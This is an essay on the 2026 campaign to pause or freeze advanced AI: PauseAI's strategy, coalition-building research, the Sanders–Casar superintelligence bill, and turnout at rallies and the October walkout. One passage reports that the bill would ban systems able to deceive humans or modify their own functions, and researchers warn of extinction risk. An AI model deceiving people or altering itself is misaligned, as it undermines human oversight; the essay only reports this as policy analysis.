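An AI summit in Pittsburgh in September gave the coalition the kind of local target Blair had described. An environmental group organized the rally outside, and its demands were about data centres: open decisions on where to build them, protection for air and water, and a say for nearby residents. Breathe Project's *Rally at AI Horizons Summit for a Smarter AI Future in Pittsburgh* (2026) lists ten people as going and mentions neither frontier AI nor Blair's coalition. Others may have come without registering, but nothing indicates that the two unions brought anyone, so there is no evidence yet from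 Pittsburgh that having unions in a coalition produces marchers.

### Keeping one demand

Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI write that a movement cannot rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They treat the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better means if one appeared. But they don't want the demand to change merely because new supporters care about other things.

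They worry that growth could ruin the movement. People might mistake it for a campaign against technology in general, or for a campaign for a Western halt that would let China win. One political party might claim it, or violent people might attach themselves to it. In response, PauseAI asks for a binding treaty and never a unilateral halt, keeps its distance from general anti-AI feeling, and chooses language and partners acceptable across the political mainstream. It refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

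These rules would make it awkward for PauseAI to work with some of the largest groups of potential protesters. Many opponents of data centres are angry at AI in general, and PauseAI doesn't want to be associated with that anger. A group that turned them all away would keep its message consistent but probably remain small.

PauseAI's own chapters also attract people with other concerns. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The volunteers try to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. PauseAI therefore has much the same problem with its own members that it expects with partners, although its charter gives it more control over what members say in its name.

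Some critics fear that a skilled politician or company could take over the movement without changing its slogan. AI companies might set up a body to regulate themselves, then win an exemption from a pause treaty for their own "safety research". Supporters who had marched for a halt might not notice the difference. The critics cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads but which, on some accounts, ended up protecting them from competition.

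PauseAI thinks experienced members can spot such traps. At a meeting of its national chapters, someone proposed ethical investment guidelines that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a member who had worked on climate change warned that companies could use the guidelines as they had used greenwashing. This is a small example, and it comes from a PauseAI volunteer, but it suggests that people from older movements could protect the demand for a pause as well as dilute it.

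### Being ready for a sudden event

In one online discussion of PauseAI, a supporter argued that the group's value might depend on an AI disaster, which it could not cause but which might produce large protests only where somebody had already built an organization. The supporter pointed to the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, after which Germany saw mass protests against nuclear power while some other countries saw almost none. The supporter attributed the German protests to a strong environmental movement that was ready to act.

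Another participant doubted that small protests do much to prepare for large ones. The sceptic had joined protests against SOPA, an American bill on online piracy, and against a railway station project in Germany. Both grew large without years of small protests by the same organizers. The sceptic guessed that a movement that fails to grow for many months probably never will, and that its early protests may even make people slightly less receptive. The supporter replied that the railway protests drew on a long history of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. The sceptic agreed that such a history mattered, but didn't think it usually consisted of small protests that slowly got bigger.

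The German case is more complicated than the supporter suggested. Germans had been marching against nuclear power since the 1970s, and many already wanted the reactors closed. Italy also reacted strongly, voting against nuclear power in a referendum that June. The organizations that were ready in Germany had members, money and decades of experience, so the example supports working with established environmental groups at least as much as it supports founding PauseAI. PauseAI has done fairly well on the sceptic's own test, since its reported crowds grew over 2026, though the counts are rough.

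Da Rui and Fournes also want to be ready for what the writers Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people than usual want to take part. PauseAI had something like one in September. Amid a surge of attention in 2026, Fournes suggested that campaigners ask President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and ask Britain to host a summit. These are clear demands on governments, but they give new supporters little to do. If "tens of thousands" is accurate, at least 20,000 people joined the British campaign in September. If all 1,000 people at the November rally came from that group, they made up at most one in twenty of those who had joined.

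### Leaving persuasion to experts

Two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book, the commentator Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would probably do more harm than good. Movements commit their members to specific demands, he wrote, but the policies that would make AI safer keep changing. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have an unworkable demand. Supporters also cannot tell whether extinction has become less likely. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expected an AI movement without such a measure to drift towards more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies.

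His point about changing policy is a strong objection to demanding a fixed technical threshold, but a weaker one to demanding a halt to anything more capable than existing systems, because that demand adjusts as the technology advances. The treaty would still need a threshold, but marchers wouldn't have to agree on it.

Leicht also feared that paid organizing would discredit existing public support. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, which he attributes to genuine opposition that the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn brought to senators' attention. If AI safety donors had been paying to organize that opposition, he argues, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. But Bannon already had a large following that trusted him, and by Leicht's account PauseAI contributed very little by comparison. The vote therefore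 looks like a success for established networks, which gives pause campaigners a reason to seek them out.

A movement might also damage experts who share its concerns. Research on other causes suggests that militant groups can help moderates if the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubted that the public could do so in AI safety, where militants and moderates may share funders. In line with his worry, the suspect in the April attack on Sam Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server. Yet five months later the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the attack had evidently not discredited caution.

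Da Rui and Fournes reply that experts can convince politicians without getting them to act. At their Brussels conference, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and asking for more support can be a polite way to decline. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong public campaign. They think AI is different because companies and governments have so much more to gain by continuing.

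Leicht would like to see experts joined by narrow organizations that represent particular groups, such as workers or artists, and campaign on the part of AI that affects them. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Unions already do something similar on AI. This approach avoids the drift he fears because nobody asks the organizations to take up a broader cause, but it would also leave the campaign for a pause without a popular base of its own.

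### Whether partners change the demand

Partners can change a movement's arguments without changing its demand. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews research on how organizations come to work together and why their alliances last. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union kept apart at first because they disagreed about women's roles. They began to cooperate after the suffragists, who still wanted the vote, started arguing that women would bring special knowledge to politics.

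The American Federation of Labor gave up more to gain a partner, broadening its policy aims before it merged with the CIO, a rival federation with wider goals. So PauseAI is right that alliances can alter a programme, although a union may consider broader aims an improvement.

A coalition can also hold together when its members have different reasons for joining. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu studied the late nineteenth-century campaign against adulterated food and found that such differences helped broaden the coalition. Western farmers joined because they feared big business in the East. The temperance union believed impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink, and the National Consumers' League wanted women to protect their households.

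Pause campaigners could do the same by letting a union talk about jobs and a church about human dignity, provided both ask for a halt. PauseAI and Pull the Plug worked this way in London, and each brought roughly half the crowd.

This is easier for a single march than for a lasting alliance. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025), drawing partly on Van Dyke and Amos, found that loose coalitions may need less agreement than ones whose members work together often. A lasting pause coalition would eventually have to decide whether to accept a compromise, and its members' reasons for wanting a pause would then matter a great deal. A union worried about jobs might accept a tax on AI profits, but a group worried about extinction would gain nothing from it. The research therefore supports a broad alliance for a march, but it gives PauseAI good reason to be cautious about a permanent one.

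### Whether one demand can attract partners

A wide range of organizations will sign a list of principles more readily than one hard demand. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups had agreed on the 34 principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which PauseAI also signed. Irreplaceable has tried to win broad support for a definite demand, a freeze, by including it in a larger platform.

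PauseAI's narrow focus may make it harder to build coalitions, since Van Dyke and Amos report that organizations with broad goals or several issues are more likely to join them. In one study covering 60 years of campus protest, groups with many concerns, such as Students for a Democratic Society, helped bring the others together. PauseAI's new professional leadership should help, as groups with paid leaders and a clear division of labor can more easily send someone to meetings. But its unwillingness to share power over what it asks for may be an obstacle, because a companion report from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) lists power sharing among ten conditions for a successful coalition.

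A broad agenda does not bring groups together unless someone connects them. Feminist organizations never joined a strike by day care workers in Berlin, although it might seem an obvious feminist cause. They were busy with other issues, and no one inside them made the strikers' case. By contrast, earlier joint work and the personal ties of five activists explain which organizations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American war in Iraq. A pause campaign may similarly depend on a few go-betweens whom union officers or ministers already trust. This evidence favors joining existing organizations over inviting them to a PauseAI meeting.

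Van Dyke and Amos also cite evidence that broad coalitions win more often. In a comparison of five Latin American countries, campaigns against free-market reforms did better where activists had formed such coalitions. Popular causes probably attract partners more easily, so the coalitions may explain only part of their success. None of this research compares a mass movement with expert persuasion, so Leicht's main claim is largely untested.

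### How much time there is

Some campaigners who want to enter unions and churches think advanced AI may well be decades away, and argue for putting some effort into slow work in case there is time for it. Da Rui and Fournes want to move faster and reach critical mass in two to three years. While asking for donations, Fournes said he was more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the money.

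Pause activists can join existing organizations without waiting for their national bodies to act. If time is as short as PauseAI fears, waiting for the AFL-CIO's next convention would be pointless, but a union local or a congregation can decide within months. People who already know each other can move much faster when something frightens them. On November 9, 2016, the day after Donald Trump's election, a coalition of student groups protested at the University of California, Merced. Van Dyke and Amos, who teach there, recall that even the campus Bakery Club brought its members.

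The Bakery Club's members saw one another regularly and shared a campus with students afraid of deportation, so they could protest against Trump without years of preparation. A serious AI accident could bring out choirs and union locals in the same way, even if they had never endorsed a pause. They would still need someone to suggest what to demand, and their members would be more likely to listen to a person they had known for a year than to a campaigner who turned up the week after the accident.

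## 2026: advocacy groups and a nurses' union back an AI freeze

In March 2026, American unions, faith groups and conservative broadcasters signed a list of general principles for limiting AI. By October the demand was a freeze, backed by 22 groups that included one union and no religious body. Activists rallied in about 50 places, with crowds in the dozens where the size is known.

### General principles in March

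A coalition announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration on March 4. Dawn reported that its 34 principles fall under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving people's agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. The signers also want labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products do serious harm.

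None of those three measures would stop a company from training a larger model. Signers also gave up very little by supporting them, which may be why the American Federation of Teachers could sign while running a training academy with money from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The individual signers ranged from Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, to Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner. Dawn names five organizations that signed: the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. Only Public Citizen later became a partner in the October walkout. The organizers may never have contacted the other four, so their absence doesn't prove that they refused to back a freeze.

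The Future of Life Institute, which helped coordinate the declaration, also launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That is more than thirteen times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Advertisements reach many people quickly but don't create local groups, and the institute had just signed up unions and churches whose members it might have reached in person.

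### From a slowdown to a freeze

Irreplaceable launched in August with three demands: a say for ordinary Americans over the uses of AI, a stake in the economy, and a slowdown, by which it meant preventing AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. It talked first about jobs, children's safety and electricity bills. By October its slogan was "Freeze AI Now". Its demand became stricter as partners joined, probably because of what happened in September, even though new partners often soften a movement's demands.

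On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning.

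Current and former employees of AI companies then spoke out. On September 8 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Two days later Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down". The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI also issued warnings within the week, and Irreplaceable put all five statements on its sign-up page for the walkout.

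Pause groups had said much the same for three years to little effect. By Charli Carpenter's criteria for which issues organizations adopt, campaigners now had better messengers and better timing. PauseAI's British branch protested at the gates of Downing Street on September 15, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to Hubinger's warning. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that only two people had come to its first protest, in 2023. Foot's report put the 10% chance of extinction at "the end of the decade", several years sooner than Hubinger had, so some of the branch's new supporters may have joined over a more frightening claim than his.

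### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders and Casar published the details of their bill on September 23. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department sets safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and win approval before releasing it. The bill's ban on superintelligence would also cover systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. According to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

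The bill may be stricter than its title suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If Brockman was right about Astra, that wording could cover a product already on sale. Press accounts of the September 23 text mention only AI that exceeds human ability, so the sponsors may have narrowed the definition.

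The bill made it easier for a union or church to take a position, because its members could vote on whether to support specific legislation rather than on whether AI might end the world. But the bill also tied the freeze to two progressive politicians, and it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That week President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

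Not all the groups worried about AI supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the government seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on one. Randall Forsberg had avoided this objection by proposing a mutual nuclear freeze.

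The bill's most unusual supporters worked for AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, as did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Such employees have leverage that few other supporters of a pause have, because the companies need their labor. So far they had endorsed the bill but had not refused to work.

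### The walkout's partners

Irreplaceable called a National Walkout to Freeze AI for Tuesday, October 20. An early version of its sign-up page listed 18 partners, and a later one listed 22. The later list, grouped by the main kind of work each partner does, was as follows:

| Type | Partners |
|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Climate Defenders, Campus Climate Network |
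| Community organizing and racial justice | Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, New York Communities for Change, 18 Million Rising |
| Youth politics | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future |
| AI campaigns | Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control, Evitable |
| Women's groups | Women's March, UltraViolet |
| Consumer advocacy | Public Citizen |
| Union | National Nurses United |
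| Other | Everyday People, Schools Drop ICE, Generation Common Good, Center for Organizing |

These groups were more varied than any PauseAI had assembled, but much less varied than those behind the March declaration. They included no church or synagogue and no obviously conservative group. Republicans who thought AI was developing too fast would have recognized few of the names.

Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US appears on the list. The reason may be ordinary, such as a late invitation, or it may be a disagreement. PauseAI rejects a unilateral halt and avoids ties to any one political party, while the walkout called for an American freeze and used Sanders's words to promote it.

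### What the partners gave, and why they joined

No partner appears to have published how many members it emailed about the walkout, or what staff or money it provided. Stop the AI Race supplied at least one speaker in San Francisco, an organizer named Max Blair. Jeremy Ornstein, who led that rally, worked for Irreplaceable itself. In Boston, the local sponsor was the Massachusetts AI Action Network, according to Boston 25 News, and students who had met through MIT's Radius programme helped to organize. Neither the network nor Radius was a national partner, so the local work on record came mostly from groups outside the partner list.

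The site arrangements are further evidence of this. Anyone could register to host a walkout. Shortly before the day, the sign-up page still listed 22 sites as "Details coming soon", so people who had signed up for them did not yet know when or where to meet. Nineteen were campuses, and the others were in Leesburg, Georgia; New Orleans; and Portland, Maine. Irreplaceable may have added the details later, but a partner with a working branch in each place could have supplied a meeting point at once.

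The partners' reasons for joining must also mostly be inferred. Personal ties probably helped, because Irreplaceable's founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and unions. Public Citizen had already signed the March declaration. Food & Water Watch had an obvious interest in the water that data centres use. Schools Drop ICE, which campaigns against immigration enforcement, presumably joined because of concerns about surveillance.

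For National Nurses United, backing an AI freeze was a small step from its earlier positions. The union had called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care after a survey in which nurses reported that it undermined their judgment. It then supported the data centre moratorium bill, which Sanders's Senate office described in March as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

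The same union can bring out large numbers when its members' contracts are at stake. According to National Nurses United's *Nurses march nationwide for safe staffing, patient protections against A.I* (2025), thousands of nurses joined rallies, marches and protests on January 16, 2025, to demand safe staffing and protection for patients from hastily introduced AI. More than 100,000 of the union's members were negotiating contracts that year. Nothing suggests that the union made a similar effort for the walkout, though a small effort would have been hard to notice, since one in a thousand of those 100,000 nurses would have added only two people to each of 50 sites.

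### October 20

The best-documented rally took place outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters there, roughly the same as the number of national partners. Most of the partners' supporters live far from San Francisco, and activists also rallied in Los Angeles, Florida and New York.

The only other count is from SUNY Purchase, where News 12 reported dozens of students. Students at Fordham University in New York City also walked out, but News 12 didn't say how many. In Boston, organizers expected people from seven universities and colleges to gather outside the State House, but there seems to be no count of how many came.

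The figure of 50 cities and campuses probably overstates the number of separate rallies. Irreplaceable listed Boston University, Northeastern, UMass Boston, MIT and Wellesley as five sites, but organizers expected students from all of them at the State House. If other cities also combined campuses, there were fewer rallies than the list suggests, though some may have been larger than the one outside OpenAI.

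The Women's March was among the partners. Millions marched under its name in 2017, but they came because of an election, and the organization's endorsement nine years later could not bring them back for a different cause. Most of the partners appear to have had a similar gap between endorsement and turnout. They agreed to be listed, but there is no public sign that many of them asked their members to leave work or class.

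The turnout of a few dozen people at each site is therefore weak evidence that members of established organizations won't march for a freeze. It is better evidence that listing their organizations as partners isn't enough to bring them, even after a month in which AI researchers had warned on the news of human extinction.

### Jobs, data centres and surveillance

Irreplaceable linked the freeze to complaints that people already had. On its walkout page, the group accused AI companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities, and promised that Americans would not give up their careers, backyards, privacy or lives for profit. It also included a photograph of disarmament marchers and mentioned the 1982 rally in Central Park. Protesters outside OpenAI carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

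The protesters News 12 interviewed had everyday worries. Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying mathematics and computer science, feared that AI would take the entry-level jobs graduates need. Another senior, Zoe Marks, said people can no longer write basic essays. At Fordham, Quincy Aust called AI dangerous and unregulated. News 12 did not report any of the three mentioning extinction, although the sign-up page had opened with it.

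A freeze would help with some of these complaints much more than others. It would ease the demand for new data centres, since companies would have no larger models to train, though they would still need computers to run existing ones. It might save some jobs that only a future model could do. But students could still use existing chatbots to write their essays. Employers and police could also keep using their current software to watch people, so meeting all the walkout's demands would leave surveillance campaigners with almost the same problem.

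This need not break up an alliance. Farmers and temperance campaigners once backed the same food laws for different reasons. But it affects how outsiders understand the demand. News 12 described the students as calling for "restrictions and guardrails" and "stronger regulations", and a congressman watching the report could have concluded that a labelling law would satisfy them.

A rally with a narrower target followed three weeks later, on November 11, when a coalition that wants a moratorium on AI in New York City's schools gathered outside Google's New York offices. Google had decided to disable its search engine for schools that switch off its AI features. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) reports that about 50 people came, from groups that included Alliance for Quality Education, Distraction Free Schools and New York Communities for Change, one of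 the walkout's partners. Coalition members in Chicago, Boulder and other cities held similar rallies the same day.

The schools rally had a named company, a recent decision to reverse and parents with an immediate stake, all of which the freeze lacked. The schools rally drew about twice as many people as the rally outside OpenAI. Yet Pak names seven groups, so if everyone came with one of them, each group brought about seven people on average. A concrete local demand seems to have helped a little, but the freeze was not the only cause that drew small crowds.

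### Two Saturdays in London

The largest pause protest of the year took place on November 21. About 1,000 people marched from near the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. PauseAI's British branch organized the march to call for an international treaty that would pause the training of the most advanced models. Most of the marchers were young. One compared the proposed treaty to the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

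Two reports put the turnout at about 1,000 people, one in Ciudad CCS, a Caracas newspaper, and the other by Mills at a small AI news site. Neither explains who did the counting, and both may have relied on PauseAI, which had reason to choose a generous estimate. No large British outlet seems to have published a count. Campaigners had also called marches on November 14 in support of a treaty, but no reliable turnout figures have appeared.

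On December 5 hundreds of people followed the same route for the March Against the Machines. Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, organized it with Pull the Plug, which had marched with PauseAI in February. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the organizers wanted regulation. Pull the Plug says on its *About Us* page that it is not anti-AI. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts, and to carry out the assemblies' decisions.

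Pull The Plug offered pay-what-you-can buses, held a placard-making evening with food, and planned an assembly for after the march. Its form for marchers, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, asked them to choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union, student or other bloc. A union member who ticks a box at home has joined as an individual, which is not bloc recruitment. Naming an organization was optional, and no report gives the number who marched with the trade unionists.

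### Comparing the crowds

The known counts from the autumn are these:

| Date | Place | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, September 17 | Technology conference, San Francisco | Stop the AI race | About two dozen |
| Tuesday, October 20 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Freeze | About two dozen |
| Tuesday, October 20 | SUNY Purchase, New York | Freeze | Dozens |
| Wednesday, November 11 | Google, New York | No AI in schools | About 50 |
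| Saturday, November 21 | London | Treaty to pause AI | About 1,000 |
| Saturday, December 5 | London | Regulation of AI | Hundreds |

Every small crowd in the table gathered in the United States on a weekday, and both large ones gathered in London on a Saturday, so these counts don't show how much of the difference is due to the day and how much to the country. The day must have mattered, because a nurse could join a march on her Saturday off but would risk her job by walking out of a Tuesday shift to demand a freeze.

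The walkout also spread its supporters across the country, while PauseAI brought its supporters to one city. A march in one place makes a better photograph, but a person in Arkansas is more likely to join a rally on her own campus than to fly to Washington. The walkout could easily have drawn more people in total than the November march, but it probably drew a smaller share of the population. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so the walkout would have needed about 5,000 protesters to match London, or 100 at each of 50 sites.

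Advance notice is harder to compare. Irreplaceable's sign-up page quotes a statement from September 14, so people who learned of the walkout there probably had five weeks at most. Five weeks is short for a union that has to put a request through its committees, although sending an email takes only an afternoon.

The two London marches make the fairest comparison because they followed the same route on the same weekday, two weeks apart. PauseAI, apparently organizing alone, seems to have drawn more people than an alliance that included a well-known protest group and asked for less. This is weak evidence against the idea that a milder demand and more partners always produce a bigger crowd, because "hundreds" could mean 200 people or 900, and some who had marched in November may have felt they had done enough.

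PauseAI also had the names of tens of thousands of people who had joined in September, frightened by the same warnings the march was about. Its success fits the view that turnout depends on alarming events, as long as somebody is ready to organize afterward. Extinction Rebellion's part in the December march provides little evidence about churches or unions, since people join Extinction Rebellion to protest. No London march tested what would happen if a large union asked its members to come.

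### Labor and faith groups in 2027

Irreplaceable did not expect to have such organizations behind it yet. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for building a base of supporters. In 2027, the group wants to bring workers, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations. It then plans to press candidates in the 2028 elections, push a new president and Congress to act in 2029, and have binding rules in force by January 1, 2030.

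Forsberg's plan for the nuclear freeze ran in nearly the opposite order, starting with organizations and then turning to the general public. This gave the campaign experienced staff and local groups before it needed crowds. There is also a case for Irreplaceable's order, since Montgomery's ministers followed their congregations into the bus boycott, and a union president may be more willing to support a freeze if members are already asking for one. But the October walkout came before Irreplaceable had either a mass base or a working coalition with labor and faith groups.

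The timetable looks slow compared with the September warnings. Hubinger's ten years had already begun, and a union that joins in 2027 will have little time to educate its members before the election. Other unions could join sooner if the nurses' union, which has already joined, took the proposal to them itself. Its officers know the people they would need to persuade and have argued with some of them about data centres.

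The new coalition would also have to agree on what it wants. Irreplaceable says its members will develop "a shared federal agenda on AI". It plans to ask candidates in 2028 to support a slowdown, but its plan does not mention a freeze. Unions that follow the AFL-CIO's policy would probably propose union-built data centres and a voice for workers in AI research. Irreplaceable would then have to decide whether partners must support a freeze to join or could bargain over it.
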